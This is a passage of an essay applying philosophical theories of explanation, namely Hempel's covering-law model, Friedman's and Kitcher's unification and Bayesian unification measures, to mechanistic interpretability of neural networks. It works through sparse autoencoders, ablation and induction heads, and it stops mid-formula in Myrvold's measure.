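# Unification and compression as standards for explaining what neural networks do

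## What it takes to explain a network's behavior

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its core is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers do not set the weights by hand but design a training process that gradually adjusts them, using examples, to improve the predictions. In almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms that result, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those mechanisms. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) gives its aim as finding the features, circuits and learned algorithms behind a network's behavior.

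Here, a behavior is a regularity in a network's outputs that an explanation has to account for. A large model has thousands of them, such as answering French questions in French, closing the brackets it opens, and keeping to a rhyme scheme. Writing down what the model does can describe a behavior accurately without explaining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a bird's appearance accurately but explain nothing a biologist wants to know about the species' development or habits. A description of a model therefore needs something beyond accuracy to count as an explanation.

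Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. This is a sensible test of success, but it assumes that people can tell when they have found the mechanism, which they cannot do from outputs alone. One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person might add and carry, but the network had learned a method that uses Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Wherever the network got the sum right, "add and carry" also predicts its answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the general worry that empirical work may rest on unexamined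 assumptions about what makes an explanation good.

### Inside a network

A network processes text in pieces, which are whole words or parts of words. For each piece, each layer computes a list of numbers, a vector called the activation. A neuron is one position in that list. Early researchers hoped to understand networks one neuron at a time, but this mostly failed because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.

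Researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that they take to represent one property of the input or one function of the model. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" as an example. If a network has this feature, its activations on French text extend further along that direction than its activations on English text.

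Networks seem to represent more features than there are numbers in a layer, which is called superposition. This works because few features are present at once. Shi and colleagues go through a case small enough to check by hand, in which a layer with two numbers is a plane and three features are arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present with strength 1, a measurement along its own arrow gives 1, and a measurement along either of the other arrows gives −½, an error called interference. Setting negative measurements to zero makes all three correct. But if all three features are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can tell from the activation whether the input had all three features or none.

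A trained network does not come with a list of its features, so researchers have to estimate them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that learns to rebuild activations from a few ingredients. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as two steps:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

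The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so most of $f$ can be zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by its own direction and adds the results to produce a copy $\hat{x}$. These directions are the columns of $W_{dec}$, and together they form the dictionary. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) uses dictionaries of 16,384 directions for each layer.

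An SAE is judged by its L0, the average number of dictionary entries active on one input, and its reconstruction error, the gap between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Fewer active entries give a shorter description of each activation but usually a less accurate reconstruction. Training balances the two either by penalizing the size of $f$ or by keeping only its K largest entries. SAEs have become the dominant method for decomposing a language model's activations, but according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), supervised methods, which start from labeled examples of the property in question, often outperform them.

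A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. To find out whether a neuron, a feature or a whole circuit affects the output, researchers ablate it, which means they remove or alter it, and check what changes. The simplest form of ablation, used in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), sets only the chosen neurons to zero. A part is causally relevant if altering it changes the output, and causally inert otherwise.

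Deng and colleagues report a positive result. They ran parallel sentences in ten languages through three models and, for each language, ranked the dictionary entries by how much more active they were on that language than on the rest. They then removed the part of the activations that lay along the directions of the top two entries. The model's loss, a score of how badly it predicts a text, rose much more for the target language than for the others. In some layers, removing two French entries together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each one separately.

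The effect of removing a single neuron depends a good deal on the size of the model. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), fixing one neuron that responds to French at zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. A weak effect from one neuron may therefore mean only that many parts of the network contribute to the behavior.

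### Bits and entropy

Several ways of comparing explanations count bits of information. An unlikely message carries more information than a likely one, and a message of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Heads on a fair coin has probability ½ and carries 1 bit. A particular result of two tosses has probability ¼ and carries 2 bits.

Suppose a bent coin lands heads seven times in eight. Heads is the likely result, so it carries only about 0.19 bits of information, while tails carries 3. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is ⅞ × 0.19 + ⅛ × 3, or about 0.54 bits. This average is the coin's entropy. Luenberger's *Information Science* (2006) does the same calculation for sunny and cloudy days in California. A coin's entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when the coin is fair, and zero when it always lands the same way.

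The word "bit" also means a binary digit, a one or a zero on a disk, and the two meanings can give different counts. Recording 1,000 tosses of the bent coin with one digit per toss takes 1,000 digits. A code that uses few digits for long runs of heads needs only about 540. A fair coin has no such regularity, so no code shortens the record on average.

### An older answer

Philosophers of science had a precise account of explanation long before anyone wanted one for neural networks. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances, where all the premises are true and the deduction needs the laws. For example, when a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, the column first dips, then climbs. That follows from the laws of thermal expansion, the poor conductivity of glass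 and the fact that the heat reaches the glass before the mercury. On this covering-law model, explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and differ only in whether the event is already known. But many deductions that fit this form explain nothing, and the model does not settle which ones do. Anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the height. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* gives the example of a falling barometer. Given the law that storms follow falling barometers, one can deduce that a storm will come, but the barometer does not cause the storm. Hempel and Oppenheim noticed a related difficulty in a footnote. Kepler's laws of planetary motion follow from Newton's laws, which explain them. They also follow from Kepler's laws conjoined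 with Boyle's law about gases, which does not explain them, and Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they had no clear criterion to separate these cases.

### An invented example

The same question arises for networks. Suppose a small network correctly sorts 1,000 sentences by language, half of them French and half English. Every sentence happens to end in a question mark or an exclamation mark. French typesetters put a space before these marks, but English ones do not. Three researchers each describe what the network does.

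One explanation is an exact table of the network's answers to all 1,000 sentences. The two languages are equally common and appear in random order, so each label carries one bit and the table takes 1,000 bits. It doesn't predict the network's answer to any other sentence.

Another researcher writes the rule "French if there is a space before the final mark", which takes, say, 150 bits to write down and predicts every label. The researcher then finds the direction in the network's activations that tracks the spacing and ablates it. No label changes, so the network did not use the spacing even though its activations encoded it.

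The last researcher writes that the network outputs "French" when patterns such as "eau" and accented vowels outweigh patterns such as "th" and "wh". This explanation takes 400 bits and also predicts every label. Ablating the directions that track these patterns reduces the network's accuracy to chance, about 50%.

One standard for choosing among the three is to prefer fewer patterns. The philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher gave this standard its classic form, in which explaining means unifying, or accounting for many facts with few independent assumptions. The table does badly because it needs a separate assumption for every fact. Both rules do well, and the spacing rule does slightly better than the letter rule because it has only one pattern.

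Another standard asks for the shortest accurate description, with length measured in bits. It ranks the spacing rule first, the letter rule next and the table last. This standard often agrees with the demand for few patterns, but not always. Writing out the letter rule in full, with an eight-bit weight for each of 2,000 three-letter strings, gives a single pattern, a weighted sum, but it takes 16,000 bits, sixteen times the length of the table. For a million sentences the weighted sum is shorter, because the table grows to a million bits and the sum stays at 16,000. Which description is shorter therefore depends on how many facts they have to cover.

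A shorter explanation also may not give more understanding. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) tie explanation closely to compression but concede that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the original file.

Those who hold that only causes explain would reject the spacing rule because, like the barometer, it indicates the result perfectly but plays no part in producing it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an account that produces the same outputs as the model from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Shi and colleagues use a finer scale, with six levels of claim about a feature. The spacing rule gets no further than a level near the bottom, which covers properties that some decoder can read off the activations. The letter rule reaches the level at which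 intervening on a feature changes the behavior. The top level is mechanistic faithfulness, which on this scale means that the account also predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. To get there, the letter rule would have to predict, for instance, how the network labels an English sentence full of French surnames after someone has ablated the accented vowels.

Someone who favors short descriptions can fairly reply that the spacing rule fails once the facts to be covered include the ablation results or 1,000 sentences without any punctuation. The shortest accurate description then mentions letters, which matches the causal explanation. This reply works only because somebody chose the extra facts, and the most informative of them came from interventions.

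Real networks contain signals like the spacing. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a model with 70 million weights, using snapshots saved throughout training. They looked for single neurons that could distinguish German text from English by comparing the neuron's activation with a threshold, and found 229 that did this well at some point in training. They then ablated each neuron by fixing it at its average value on English text. Ablating most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on the prediction of either language, but ablating one of them in the finished model raised the loss on German text by over 10%.

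The null results need careful interpretation because ablating neurons one at a time can miss a signal that several carry in parallel. The paired French removals of Deng and colleagues suggest that this happens, so some of the 229 may matter more than they appear to. The history of the one important neuron is harder to explain away. By the 13th snapshot it already separated the two languages well, scoring 0.9 out of a perfect 1. Ablating it still worsened the model's performance by only 0.4% at the 20th snapshot, but by more than 10% at the 100th. "This neuron is active on German text" was a short and accurate description early in training, when the model hardly depended on the neuron.

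## Explanation as unification in Friedman and Kitcher

Hempel and Oppenheim could not say why Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws but the conjunction of Kepler's and Boyle's laws does not. Friedman's *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) offers an answer by first asking what feature of an explanation gives people understanding.

Friedman's opening example is water turning to steam. Heat speeds up the molecules until they overcome the forces between them and fly apart. This relates a regularity in the behavior of water to one in the behavior of molecules, and Friedman thought explanations in the physical sciences typically did this. A network's behaviors are regularities too, so the explanations interpretability researchers want are more like this one than like explanations of single events.

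Friedman found fault with existing accounts of how explanations give understanding. For Hempel, an explanation shows that an event was to be expected, but anyone who sees a barometer fall can expect a storm without understanding why it comes. Other philosophers held that explanations trace unfamiliar things back to familiar ones. Physicists often do the reverse, as when they explain the reflection of light by the behavior of electromagnetic waves, and most people are familiar with refrigerators without understanding them. Stephen Toulmin held that scientists in each period regard certain phenomena as natural and explain the rest by relating them to these. Friedman granted that this view has some historical support, but he wanted a standard that does not change with scientists' tastes, and he thought it mere prejudice to regard some phenomena as more self-explanatory than others.

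### Swapping one mystery for another

If no fact is self-explanatory, the basic facts in an explanation are as puzzling as the facts they explain. This makes it harder to answer the old objection that science only replaces one puzzle with another.

Friedman used the kinetic theory of gases as a test case. Physicists can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, from the premise that a gas consists of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Friedman agreed with the objector that this derivation alone would add nothing to anyone's understanding, because it would replace one brute fact (a fact accepted without explanation) with another.

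The premise that gases consist of molecules obeying the laws of mechanics yields the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. It also yields Graham's law, about how fast gases diffuse, and explains how much heat gases need to warm up. Physicists once had three independent brute facts about gases, and now they have one. The laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws for the planets and Galileo's law for falling bodies. For Friedman, the essence of scientific explanation is that it reduces the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as given.

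Friedman therefore called understanding global. The usual reply to the objector was that scientists explain one thing at a time, and that an unexplained fact can still explain another. Friedman thought this inadequate because the objector can still ask how anyone's total understanding grows. On the global view, it grows because the total number of unexplained facts falls, even if the remaining facts are as strange as those of quantum mechanics. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, contrasts this with local explanations, such as that a penny conducts electricity because it is copper, or that a carpet has a stain because a clumsy professor knocked over the ink. We can judge each of those separately, but on Friedman's view we can judge an explanation only by how it changes the whole body of accepted knowledge.

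Friedman's account resolves the case that troubled Hempel and Oppenheim, the conjunction of Kepler's and Boyle's laws. Someone who accepts the conjunction still accepts as many independent laws as before, so it explains neither law. This argument requires a way to count laws, and Friedman's formal method for counting them had technical problems.

The point largely carries over to networks. Suppose a researcher explains why a model correctly completes a rare surname by citing two of its components. It may be just as puzzling that the model has those components. If they account for nothing else, the researcher has replaced one brute fact with another. But if they also account for how the model continues repeated sentences and copies serial numbers, the number of brute facts falls from three to one.

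### Kitcher's argument patterns

Kitcher developed the same idea in another way in *Explanatory Unification* (1981), and much more fully in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). He agreed with Friedman that scientists should reduce what they have to accept as ultimate, but thought they should count patterns of reasoning. On his account, scientists advance understanding when they derive many conclusions by reusing the same few patterns.

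Kitcher builds a pattern out of sentences with blanks in them. Take the sentence "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia". An allele is a version of a gene, and an organism is homozygous for an allele if it inherited that version from both parents. Replacing the specific terms with letters gives the schematic sentence "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter, here the name of an allele for A and the name of a trait for P. A schematic argument is a sequence of schematic sentences, and a classification specifies which are premises, which follow from which, and by what rules.

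An argument pattern consists of a schematic argument, its filling instructions and its classification. A derivation fits the pattern if it has the same number of lines as the schematic argument, each line comes from the corresponding schematic sentence according to the filling instructions, and each line plays the role the classification gives it.

Patterns differ in stringency, or how hard it is for an argument to fit them. Kitcher regards a pattern as degenerate if it has no blanks, and so fits only one argument, or if it restricts neither the logic nor the vocabulary, and so fits every argument. The patterns in a logic textbook fix the form of the inference but let any subject matter fill the blanks, whereas a scientific pattern usually fixes some of the vocabulary as well. In the example above, only an allele can replace A.

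### Mendel's genetics as a pattern

Kitcher's simplest worked case is a pattern for Mendelian genetics, slightly shortened here:

1. There are two alleles, A and a. A is dominant and a is recessive.
2. Individuals with AA or Aa have trait P. Individuals with aa have trait P′.
3. The individuals in the family tree have such-and-such pairs of alleles, which are consistent with their observed traits.
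4. An individual passes each of its two alleles to a given offspring with probability ½.
5. The expected distribution of allele pairs among the offspring of each cross is D.
6. The expected distribution of traits among the offspring is E.

Sentences 1 to 4 are premises. The distribution of allele pairs follows from 3 and 4 by the rules of probability, and the distribution of traits follows from the distribution of allele pairs and 2.

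Let P be tallness in pea plants and P′ shortness, and cross two plants that are both Aa. Each passes on a with probability ½, so a quarter of the offspring should be aa and short, and three quarters should be tall. Now let a be the sickling allele in humans and P′ sickle-cell anemia. If both parents carry one copy of a, each child has a one-in-four chance of the disease. The same six lines account for both distributions, though pea plants and human blood have little in common.

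In *1953 and All That*, Kitcher (1984) observes that the great classical geneticists stated very few general laws, which makes it puzzling what their theory consists of. Their writings are full of particular claims about fruit flies, maize and bread molds, yet a person can know genetics without knowing the genetics of any of these. Kitcher's answer is that students learn a way of reasoning that they can apply to organisms nobody has studied yet. Similarly, he argues that physics students who know the equations but cannot do the exercises at the end of the chapter do not understand the theory. Sharkey and colleagues use a similar test for understanding a network, the ability to predict its behavior on arbitrary inputs.

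The genetics pattern also shows how an explanation can improve. The Mendel pattern covers only traits that depend on one gene with two alleles, one of them fully dominant. A refined version allows any number of genes and alleles. The next version, which Kitcher names after the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, covers genes that lie on the same chromosome and tend to be inherited together. It has a blank where geneticists fill in, case by case, the probability that two genes are inherited together, which ranges from 0.5 to 1. The last version also replaces the fixed ½ in sentence 4 with a blank, because some alleles are passed to more than half of the offspring. It makes sentence 2 a conclusion, derived from the DNA sequences of the alleles and the biology of the cell. Kitcher admits that biologists know too little about cells and embryos to complete that derivation, though they come close for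 sickle-cell anemia.

More detail does not always improve an explanation. Genes on different chromosomes pass to offspring independently of each other. The usual explanation is that chromosomes line up in pairs, the members of each pair separate into different sex cells, and the way one pair separates does not affect the others. Kitcher argued that a molecular account of the same events would be a worse explanation, regardless of the limits of human brains. The usual explanation identifies a kind of process, in which some force separates paired things. Processes of that kind have no common structure at the molecular level, so a molecular account would miss what they share. A complete record of the arithmetic in a network has the same defect. It would be accurate, but it would not show that the network did the same thing on two different inputs.

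### The explanatory store

Kitcher judges patterns together, just as Friedman judged laws together. Let K be the set of statements that a scientific community accepts. A derivation is acceptable if all its premises belong to K and each step is deductively valid. The explanatory store, E(K), is the set of acceptable derivations that best unifies K. A derivation is an explanation, for people who accept K, if it belongs to E(K).

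To find the best set, Kitcher looks at the patterns behind each candidate. The patterns must satisfy a condition called completeness, meaning that anyone who uses a pattern must count every acceptable derivation that fits it as an explanation. In Kitcher's example, a person uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars but refuses to count a derivation of the path of Venus by the same pattern as an explanation, so their views on explanation are incoherent.

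The unifying power of a set of patterns rises with the number of different conclusions the patterns yield and with their stringency, and it falls with the number of patterns.

One of Kitcher's best arguments for this indirect procedure concerns the noble gases, such as neon, which do not form compounds with other elements. Each encounter between neon and another substance has a complete causal history. In all of these histories the neon atoms have full outer electron shells, but the histories share other features too. Chemists single out the full shells because they have a general theory of bonding, in which atoms combine by transferring or sharing electrons to fill their outer shells. Kitcher concludes that people learn which feature is the fundamental mechanism from the general theory, and would not learn it by studying the cases one by one.

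An interpretability researcher can reasonably reply that ablation can show, without any general theory, which parts of a network affect a single behavior. But ablation only produces a list of parts for each behavior. Kitcher's argument still applies when we ask whether parts on two such lists do the same job, because that is a question about what the behaviors have in common.

Unification also covers non-causal explanations. A smooth curve that runs from below zero to above zero must cross zero, as anyone who draws it can see. Bernard Bolzano accepted that the drawing convinces people but wanted a proof from the properties of numbers that gave the reason for the theorem. No cause is involved, so Kitcher explains this preference by unification. The pattern of argument in the numerical proof also yields theorems that arguments from drawings cannot prove. Some facts about networks have non-causal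 explanations too. When three features at equal strength cancel in a layer with two numbers, the reason is the geometry of three arrows in a plane.

### The induction pattern

If we apply Kitcher's account to a network, K contains statements about the network's behaviors and whatever researchers have established about its internal parts. The patterns are then templates for mechanisms, with blanks for particular parts and inputs. The best-known candidate is induction, the tendency to predict that what followed a piece of text earlier will follow it again.

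A model processes text in pieces called tokens. The template involves attention heads, the components that move information from one token's position to another's. For each token, a head computes a weight for every token up to that point and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. Researchers say the head attends to the tokens with high weight.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a mechanism with two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies into each position information about the token just before it, so if the text contains A followed by B, the position of B records that A came before it. When A appears again, the head in the later layer, called the induction head, attends from the new A to positions that record a preceding A, and so to B. It then copies B, which makes the model more likely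 to output B next. The induction head depends on the earlier head's output, so it must be in a later layer. Olsson and colleagues report that models with two layers have induction heads but models with one layer do not.

In Kitcher's format, the template is as follows:

1. The text contains token A followed by token B, and its latest token is A again.
2. Head H₁ copies into each position information about the preceding token.
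3. Head H₂, in a later layer, attends from the latest token to the position that came just after the earlier copy of that token.
4. H₂ raises the model's score for the token it attends to.
5. The rest of the network does not cancel this increase.
6. The model is more likely to output B than it would be without H₂.

The filling instructions are to replace A and B with tokens from the text, and H₁ and H₂ with particular heads in the model under study. Sentences 1 to 5 are premises, though a more ambitious version would derive 3 from 2 and the weights of H₂, much as the molecular version of genetics derives traits from DNA. The conclusion follows from 1, 3, 4 and 5. People who describe the mechanism informally usually leave out the premise that nothing cancels the increase, but the derivation is not valid without it.

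The table fills in the blanks for three behaviors. The sentence about the cat comes from Olsson and colleagues, and the other two inputs are invented.

| Behavior | Input | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sentence | "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" | "cat" | "sat" |
| Completing a rare surname | A story about Ms. Zelvarro, ending in "Zel" | "Zel" | "varro" |
| Repeating a meaningless sequence | "lamp seven of green lamp" | "lamp" | "seven" |

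H₁ and H₂ are the same two heads in all three rows. Without the template, we might explain each behavior separately. Perhaps the model has learned from its training text that cats often sit, and perhaps it has learned how certain surnames end. Such learned associations could not explain the third row, because "seven" does not usually follow "lamp" in ordinary text. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, and the rule works whatever A and B are.

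Olsson and colleagues test only sentences 3 and 4 of the template. To count as an induction head, a head must attend to the token that came after the earlier copy and must raise that token's score. This definition does not mention H₁. They chose it because tracing the weights is much harder in large models, and they then tried to show that, in small models, heads that pass the test also work by the two-head mechanism. A researcher who finds an induction head in a large model by this test has therefore not yet established the sentence about H₁.

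Kitcher's demand for deductive validity is also hard to meet here. A real head spreads its attention over several positions, so "attends to the position after the earlier copy" is only approximately true. Kitcher notes the same problem in science, where people still explain trajectories with Newtonian mechanics although they no longer believe it is exactly true, and he treats the strict requirement as an idealization. Descriptions of networks are usually approximate, so a careful researcher would write "puts most of its attention on" and draw a conclusion only about how much more likely B becomes on average.

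### What a catalogue of circuits lacks

Suppose researchers have found a circuit for each of 30 behaviors of a model, and have checked by ablation that the model uses every one of them. Their 30 accounts of causally relevant parts are accurate, but together they are still a poor explanation by Kitcher's standard, because they use 30 argument patterns that each yield one conclusion.

To improve the explanation, researchers would need to describe each part's role in terms that could apply to other parts. Finding more circuits would not be enough. For example, "H₂ attends to the token that came after the earlier copy of the latest token" describes a role that other heads can fill, whereas "Head 3 in layer 5 attends to the second half of the surname" describes one case. The general description lets researchers recognize that circuits they found separately, and perhaps named differently, follow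 one template.

Researchers would also have to accept the template wherever its premises hold. If the same two heads do the same things on computer code, completeness requires researchers who explain surname predictions by induction to explain the code predictions that way too. A catalogue would not require this, because an entry about surnames has no consequences for code. But completeness applies only to derivations whose premises researchers already accept. If H₂ attends somewhere else on certain inputs, the template does not apply to those inputs, and they do not contradict it. To predict when the heads will behave as described, researchers need something the template does not contain, such as a derivation of sentence 3 from the weights.

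Now suppose that 12 of the 30 behaviors are cases of induction and the other 18 have nothing in common. One template and 18 separate circuits make 19 patterns, which yield the same 30 conclusions. Kitcher's factors do not all favor this change. The catalogue has more patterns, but it is also more stringent, because a circuit description with no blanks is as stringent as a pattern can be. This case is easy to set aside, because Kitcher treats a pattern that fits only one argument as degenerate.

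Olsson and colleagues hypothesize a looser version of induction, in which the earlier tokens only have to be similar to A and B. They have causal evidence for their account in small models and mostly correlational evidence in large ones. The looser version's unifying power is harder to judge. If its template covered 20 of the 30 behaviors, the number of patterns would fall to 11, but the template would also be less stringent, and how much less depends on what counts as similar. Morgan's pattern in genetics also has a value to fill in, the probability that two genes are inherited together, but geneticists can measure that probability in some crosses and use it in others. There is no agreed measure of token similarity that could be used in the same way.

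Kitcher declines to discuss how to trade off the three factors, and so gives no rule for weighing 8 fewer patterns against a loss of stringency. Kitcher also offers no general way to compare the stringency of two patterns, and accepts that for some possible K there may be no fact about which set of patterns is best. Kitcher argues that this rarely matters in practice, because actual scientific disputes are usually clear enough for the incomplete criteria to decide them. That may be true of the historical cases Kitcher chose, in which scientists had already settled on the winner. But in the network example the rivals differ in both stringency and number of patterns, and researchers have no settled verdict to check the criteria against.

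Kitcher later wrote, in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science* (2013), that philosophers had sought a general account of explanation since 1950 without finding one, although they had assembled some valuable tools. Interpretability researchers who take up the idea of unification also lack such an account. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) refers to Kitcher's work and expresses the hope that law-like principles will simplify and unify explanations of networks, but it lists the right measure of simplicity as an open question.

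## Measures of unification, from counting laws to Bayesian scores

Kitcher gave no rule for weighing fewer patterns against stricter ones. Friedman's standard, which counts the independent laws that people have to accept, looks easier to apply but needs a rule for what makes one law. Without such a rule, physicists could join the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and" and count the result as one law, though nobody would understand the world any better.

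Counting the parts of a sentence does not work either, because anyone can split any sentence into logically equivalent parts. Friedman's method is to choose any consequence P of a law S and replace S with the pair "P" and "if P, then S", which is logically equivalent to S. This turns the laws of mechanics into two laws, and repeating it gives three or four.

### Friedman's count

Friedman's solution was to bring in evidence. A statement is acceptable independently of another if there are sufficient grounds for accepting the first that are not also sufficient for accepting the second. Experiments on gases can give physicists good grounds for the Boyle-Charles law but not for all of mechanics. However, their only grounds for "if the Boyle-Charles law holds, then the laws of mechanics hold" may be that they already accept mechanics, in which case the recipe does not turn mechanics into two laws.

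The rest of the definition is relative to K, the set of laws that a scientific community accepts:

- A partition of a statement S is a set of statements that are together equivalent to S, each of them acceptable independently of S.
- A statement is K-atomic if it has no partition.
- The K-cardinality of a set of laws is the smallest number of K-atomic statements that are together equivalent to the set.
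- S reduces a set if adding S to the set lowers its K-cardinality.

Adding a statement to a set can lower its K-cardinality. Suppose the set consists of the Boyle-Charles law and Graham's law, so its K-cardinality is two. If we add the laws of mechanics for molecules, the K-cardinality falls to one, because both gas laws follow from the mechanics, which is therefore equivalent to the whole enlarged set. If we instead add the conjunction of the two gas laws, the K-cardinality stays at two, because the conjunction has a partition and so is not K-atomic.

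On Friedman's definition, a law explains a consequence if people can accept the consequence independently of the law, and the law reduces the set of all such consequences. Mechanics therefore explains the Boyle-Charles law, but a conjunction never explains the laws it joins. In *Explanation = unification?* (2017), Roche and Sober showed that the definition amounts to requiring that the explaining law be K-atomic and have at least two consequences that people can accept independently of it and of each other. They also point out an advantage over Kitcher's theory, which is that Friedman's definition lets a law and a deeper law behind it both explain the same fact, while Kitcher's theory allows only one explanation.

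### Kitcher's counterexample and the repairs

Kitcher found a serious fault in Friedman's definition in 1976. The first law of thermodynamics states how heat and work change the energy of a system. Together with the Boyle-Charles law, it entails the law of adiabatic expansion, which describes how a gas behaves when it expands without gaining or losing heat. This derivation is a good explanation by any ordinary standard. But physicists have separate grounds for the two premises, so the premises form a partition of their conjunction. The conjunction is therefore not K-atomic, and on Friedman's definition it explains nothing. Friedman's allowance for good explanations with an irrelevant law added does not help here, because the derivation needs both laws.

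Explanations of networks have the same form. The induction template combines a premise about one attention head with a premise about another, and researchers test each premise separately.

Gemes (1994), in *Explanation, Unification, & Content*, argued that a stricter notion of a statement's content makes Friedman's account immune to such cases. Roche and Sober doubt this. As they read it, Gemes's proposal changes the definition of K-atomic, but a conjunction of separately supported laws still is not K-atomic and so still cannot explain.

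Their own repair counts only relevant consequences. They say that X relevantly entails Y if the derivation depends on every non-logical term in X, so that replacing any one occurrence of a term with some other term could break it. "Fa and Ga" entails "Fa", but the derivation works whatever we put in place of G, so the entailment is not relevant. The two gas premises do relevantly entail the law of adiabatic expansion. Counting only relevant consequences removes the premises themselves from the set that their conjunction has to reduce. If the conjunction relevantly entails three independently acceptable laws, adding it to the set lowers the count from three to two, so it explains all three. By the same arithmetic, an explanation that rests on four separately established facts about a network's parts has to cover at least five behaviors.

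Roche and Sober nevertheless think that Friedman's approach fails for a different reason, its reliance on evidence. Suppose two research groups accept the same three claims: a certain head copies whatever followed the earlier occurrence of a token, the model continues repeated sentences, and the model completes rare surnames. The first group measured both behaviors before anyone looked at the head. The second studied the head first, deduced both behaviors and never tested them. On Friedman's definition, the head explains the behaviors for the first group but not for the second, whose only grounds for believing in them come from the head. Roche and Sober object that whether one thing explains another should not depend on who has which evidence. They add that an explanatory derivation normally does not mention the evidence for its premises.

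One way to avoid this problem is to call two statements independent if some possible evidence would support one without the other, whatever evidence anyone has. But every generalization then splits into independent parts, so none is K-atomic and none explains anything. For example, "the head does this on all text" is equivalent to "it does this on English prose" together with "it does this on everything else", and some possible evidence would support either half without the other.

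Salmon had already raised this kind of splitting with Friedman. Friedman replied that people usually accept the halves of a law only because they accept the whole law, and that if they had tested the halves directly, the general law would merely summarize what they knew. I find this hard to accept for networks, because it implies that researchers who tested the head separately on prose and on code would make their general claim less explanatory by checking it more thoroughly.

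### Scoring a whole body of knowledge

Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert kept Friedman's global view of understanding but replaced the count with a balance of gains and losses in unification. They proposed the account in 1994, and *Unification and Explanation* (Schurz 2014) restates it. Each accepted statement has a weight that reflects its complexity, and general or theoretical statements weigh more than particular observations. A statement is either basic or can be inferred from the basic ones. A new hypothesis lowers the system's unification by its full weight if it has to be added as a basic statement, while an unexplained observation leaves it unchanged. When a hypothesis explains an observation, unification rises by the observation's weight.

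Suppose each observation weighs 1 and a new law weighs 6. A law that explains one observation lowers the system's balance by 5, and a law that explains ten raises it by 4. The numbers are invented, and Schurz states only that the balance turns positive once a law explains enough observations. This is how a measure of unification should behave, but applying it to a network would first require deciding how much a claim about an attention head weighs.

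The account also shows why a true causal story can be unsatisfying. In Schurz's example, Peter is flying past a third-floor window. Hearing that he was flying past the fifth-floor window a second ago explains little, although this is the cause and anyone could have predicted the result from it. The new premise needs an explanation as much as the original fact did. Hearing that the fire brigade is testing a jumping sheet helps much more, because that fits with what people already know about fire brigades. Similarly, saying that a model output "sat" because its last layer's activations favored "sat" is true but unhelpful.

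Schurz and Lambert give a derivation the full gain only if it is deductive and cites causes, and a fraction if it merely predicts. Victor Gijsbers agreed that their score works as intended, but argued that unification matters to explanation only because unifying premises tend to be better confirmed. Schurz replied that unification also gives people a more complete and deeper picture of the world. Roche and Sober share some of Gijsbers's suspicion. They think the idea that explanation is unification is appealing partly because people confuse what explains the facts with what the facts support.

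### Facts that carry information about each other

The question of support has a cleaner mathematical answer. In 2003 Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, proposed a measure that uses probabilities and needs no count of laws. Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities and raise the probability of a hypothesis when it predicted the evidence better than its rivals did. Myrvold first defines how much information two facts carry about each other, given background knowledge $b$:

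$$I(p_1,p_2\mid b)=\log_2\frac{\Pr(p_1\,\&\,p_2\mid b)}{\Pr(p_1\mid b)\,\Pr(p_2\mid b)}$$

This is zero if the facts are independent and positive if learning one makes the other more likely. The degree to which a hypothesis $h$ unifies the facts is the information they carry about each other given $h$, minus the information they carry without it:

$$U(p_1,p_2;h\mid b)=I(p_1,p_2\mid h\,\&\,b)-I(p_1,p_2\mid b)$$

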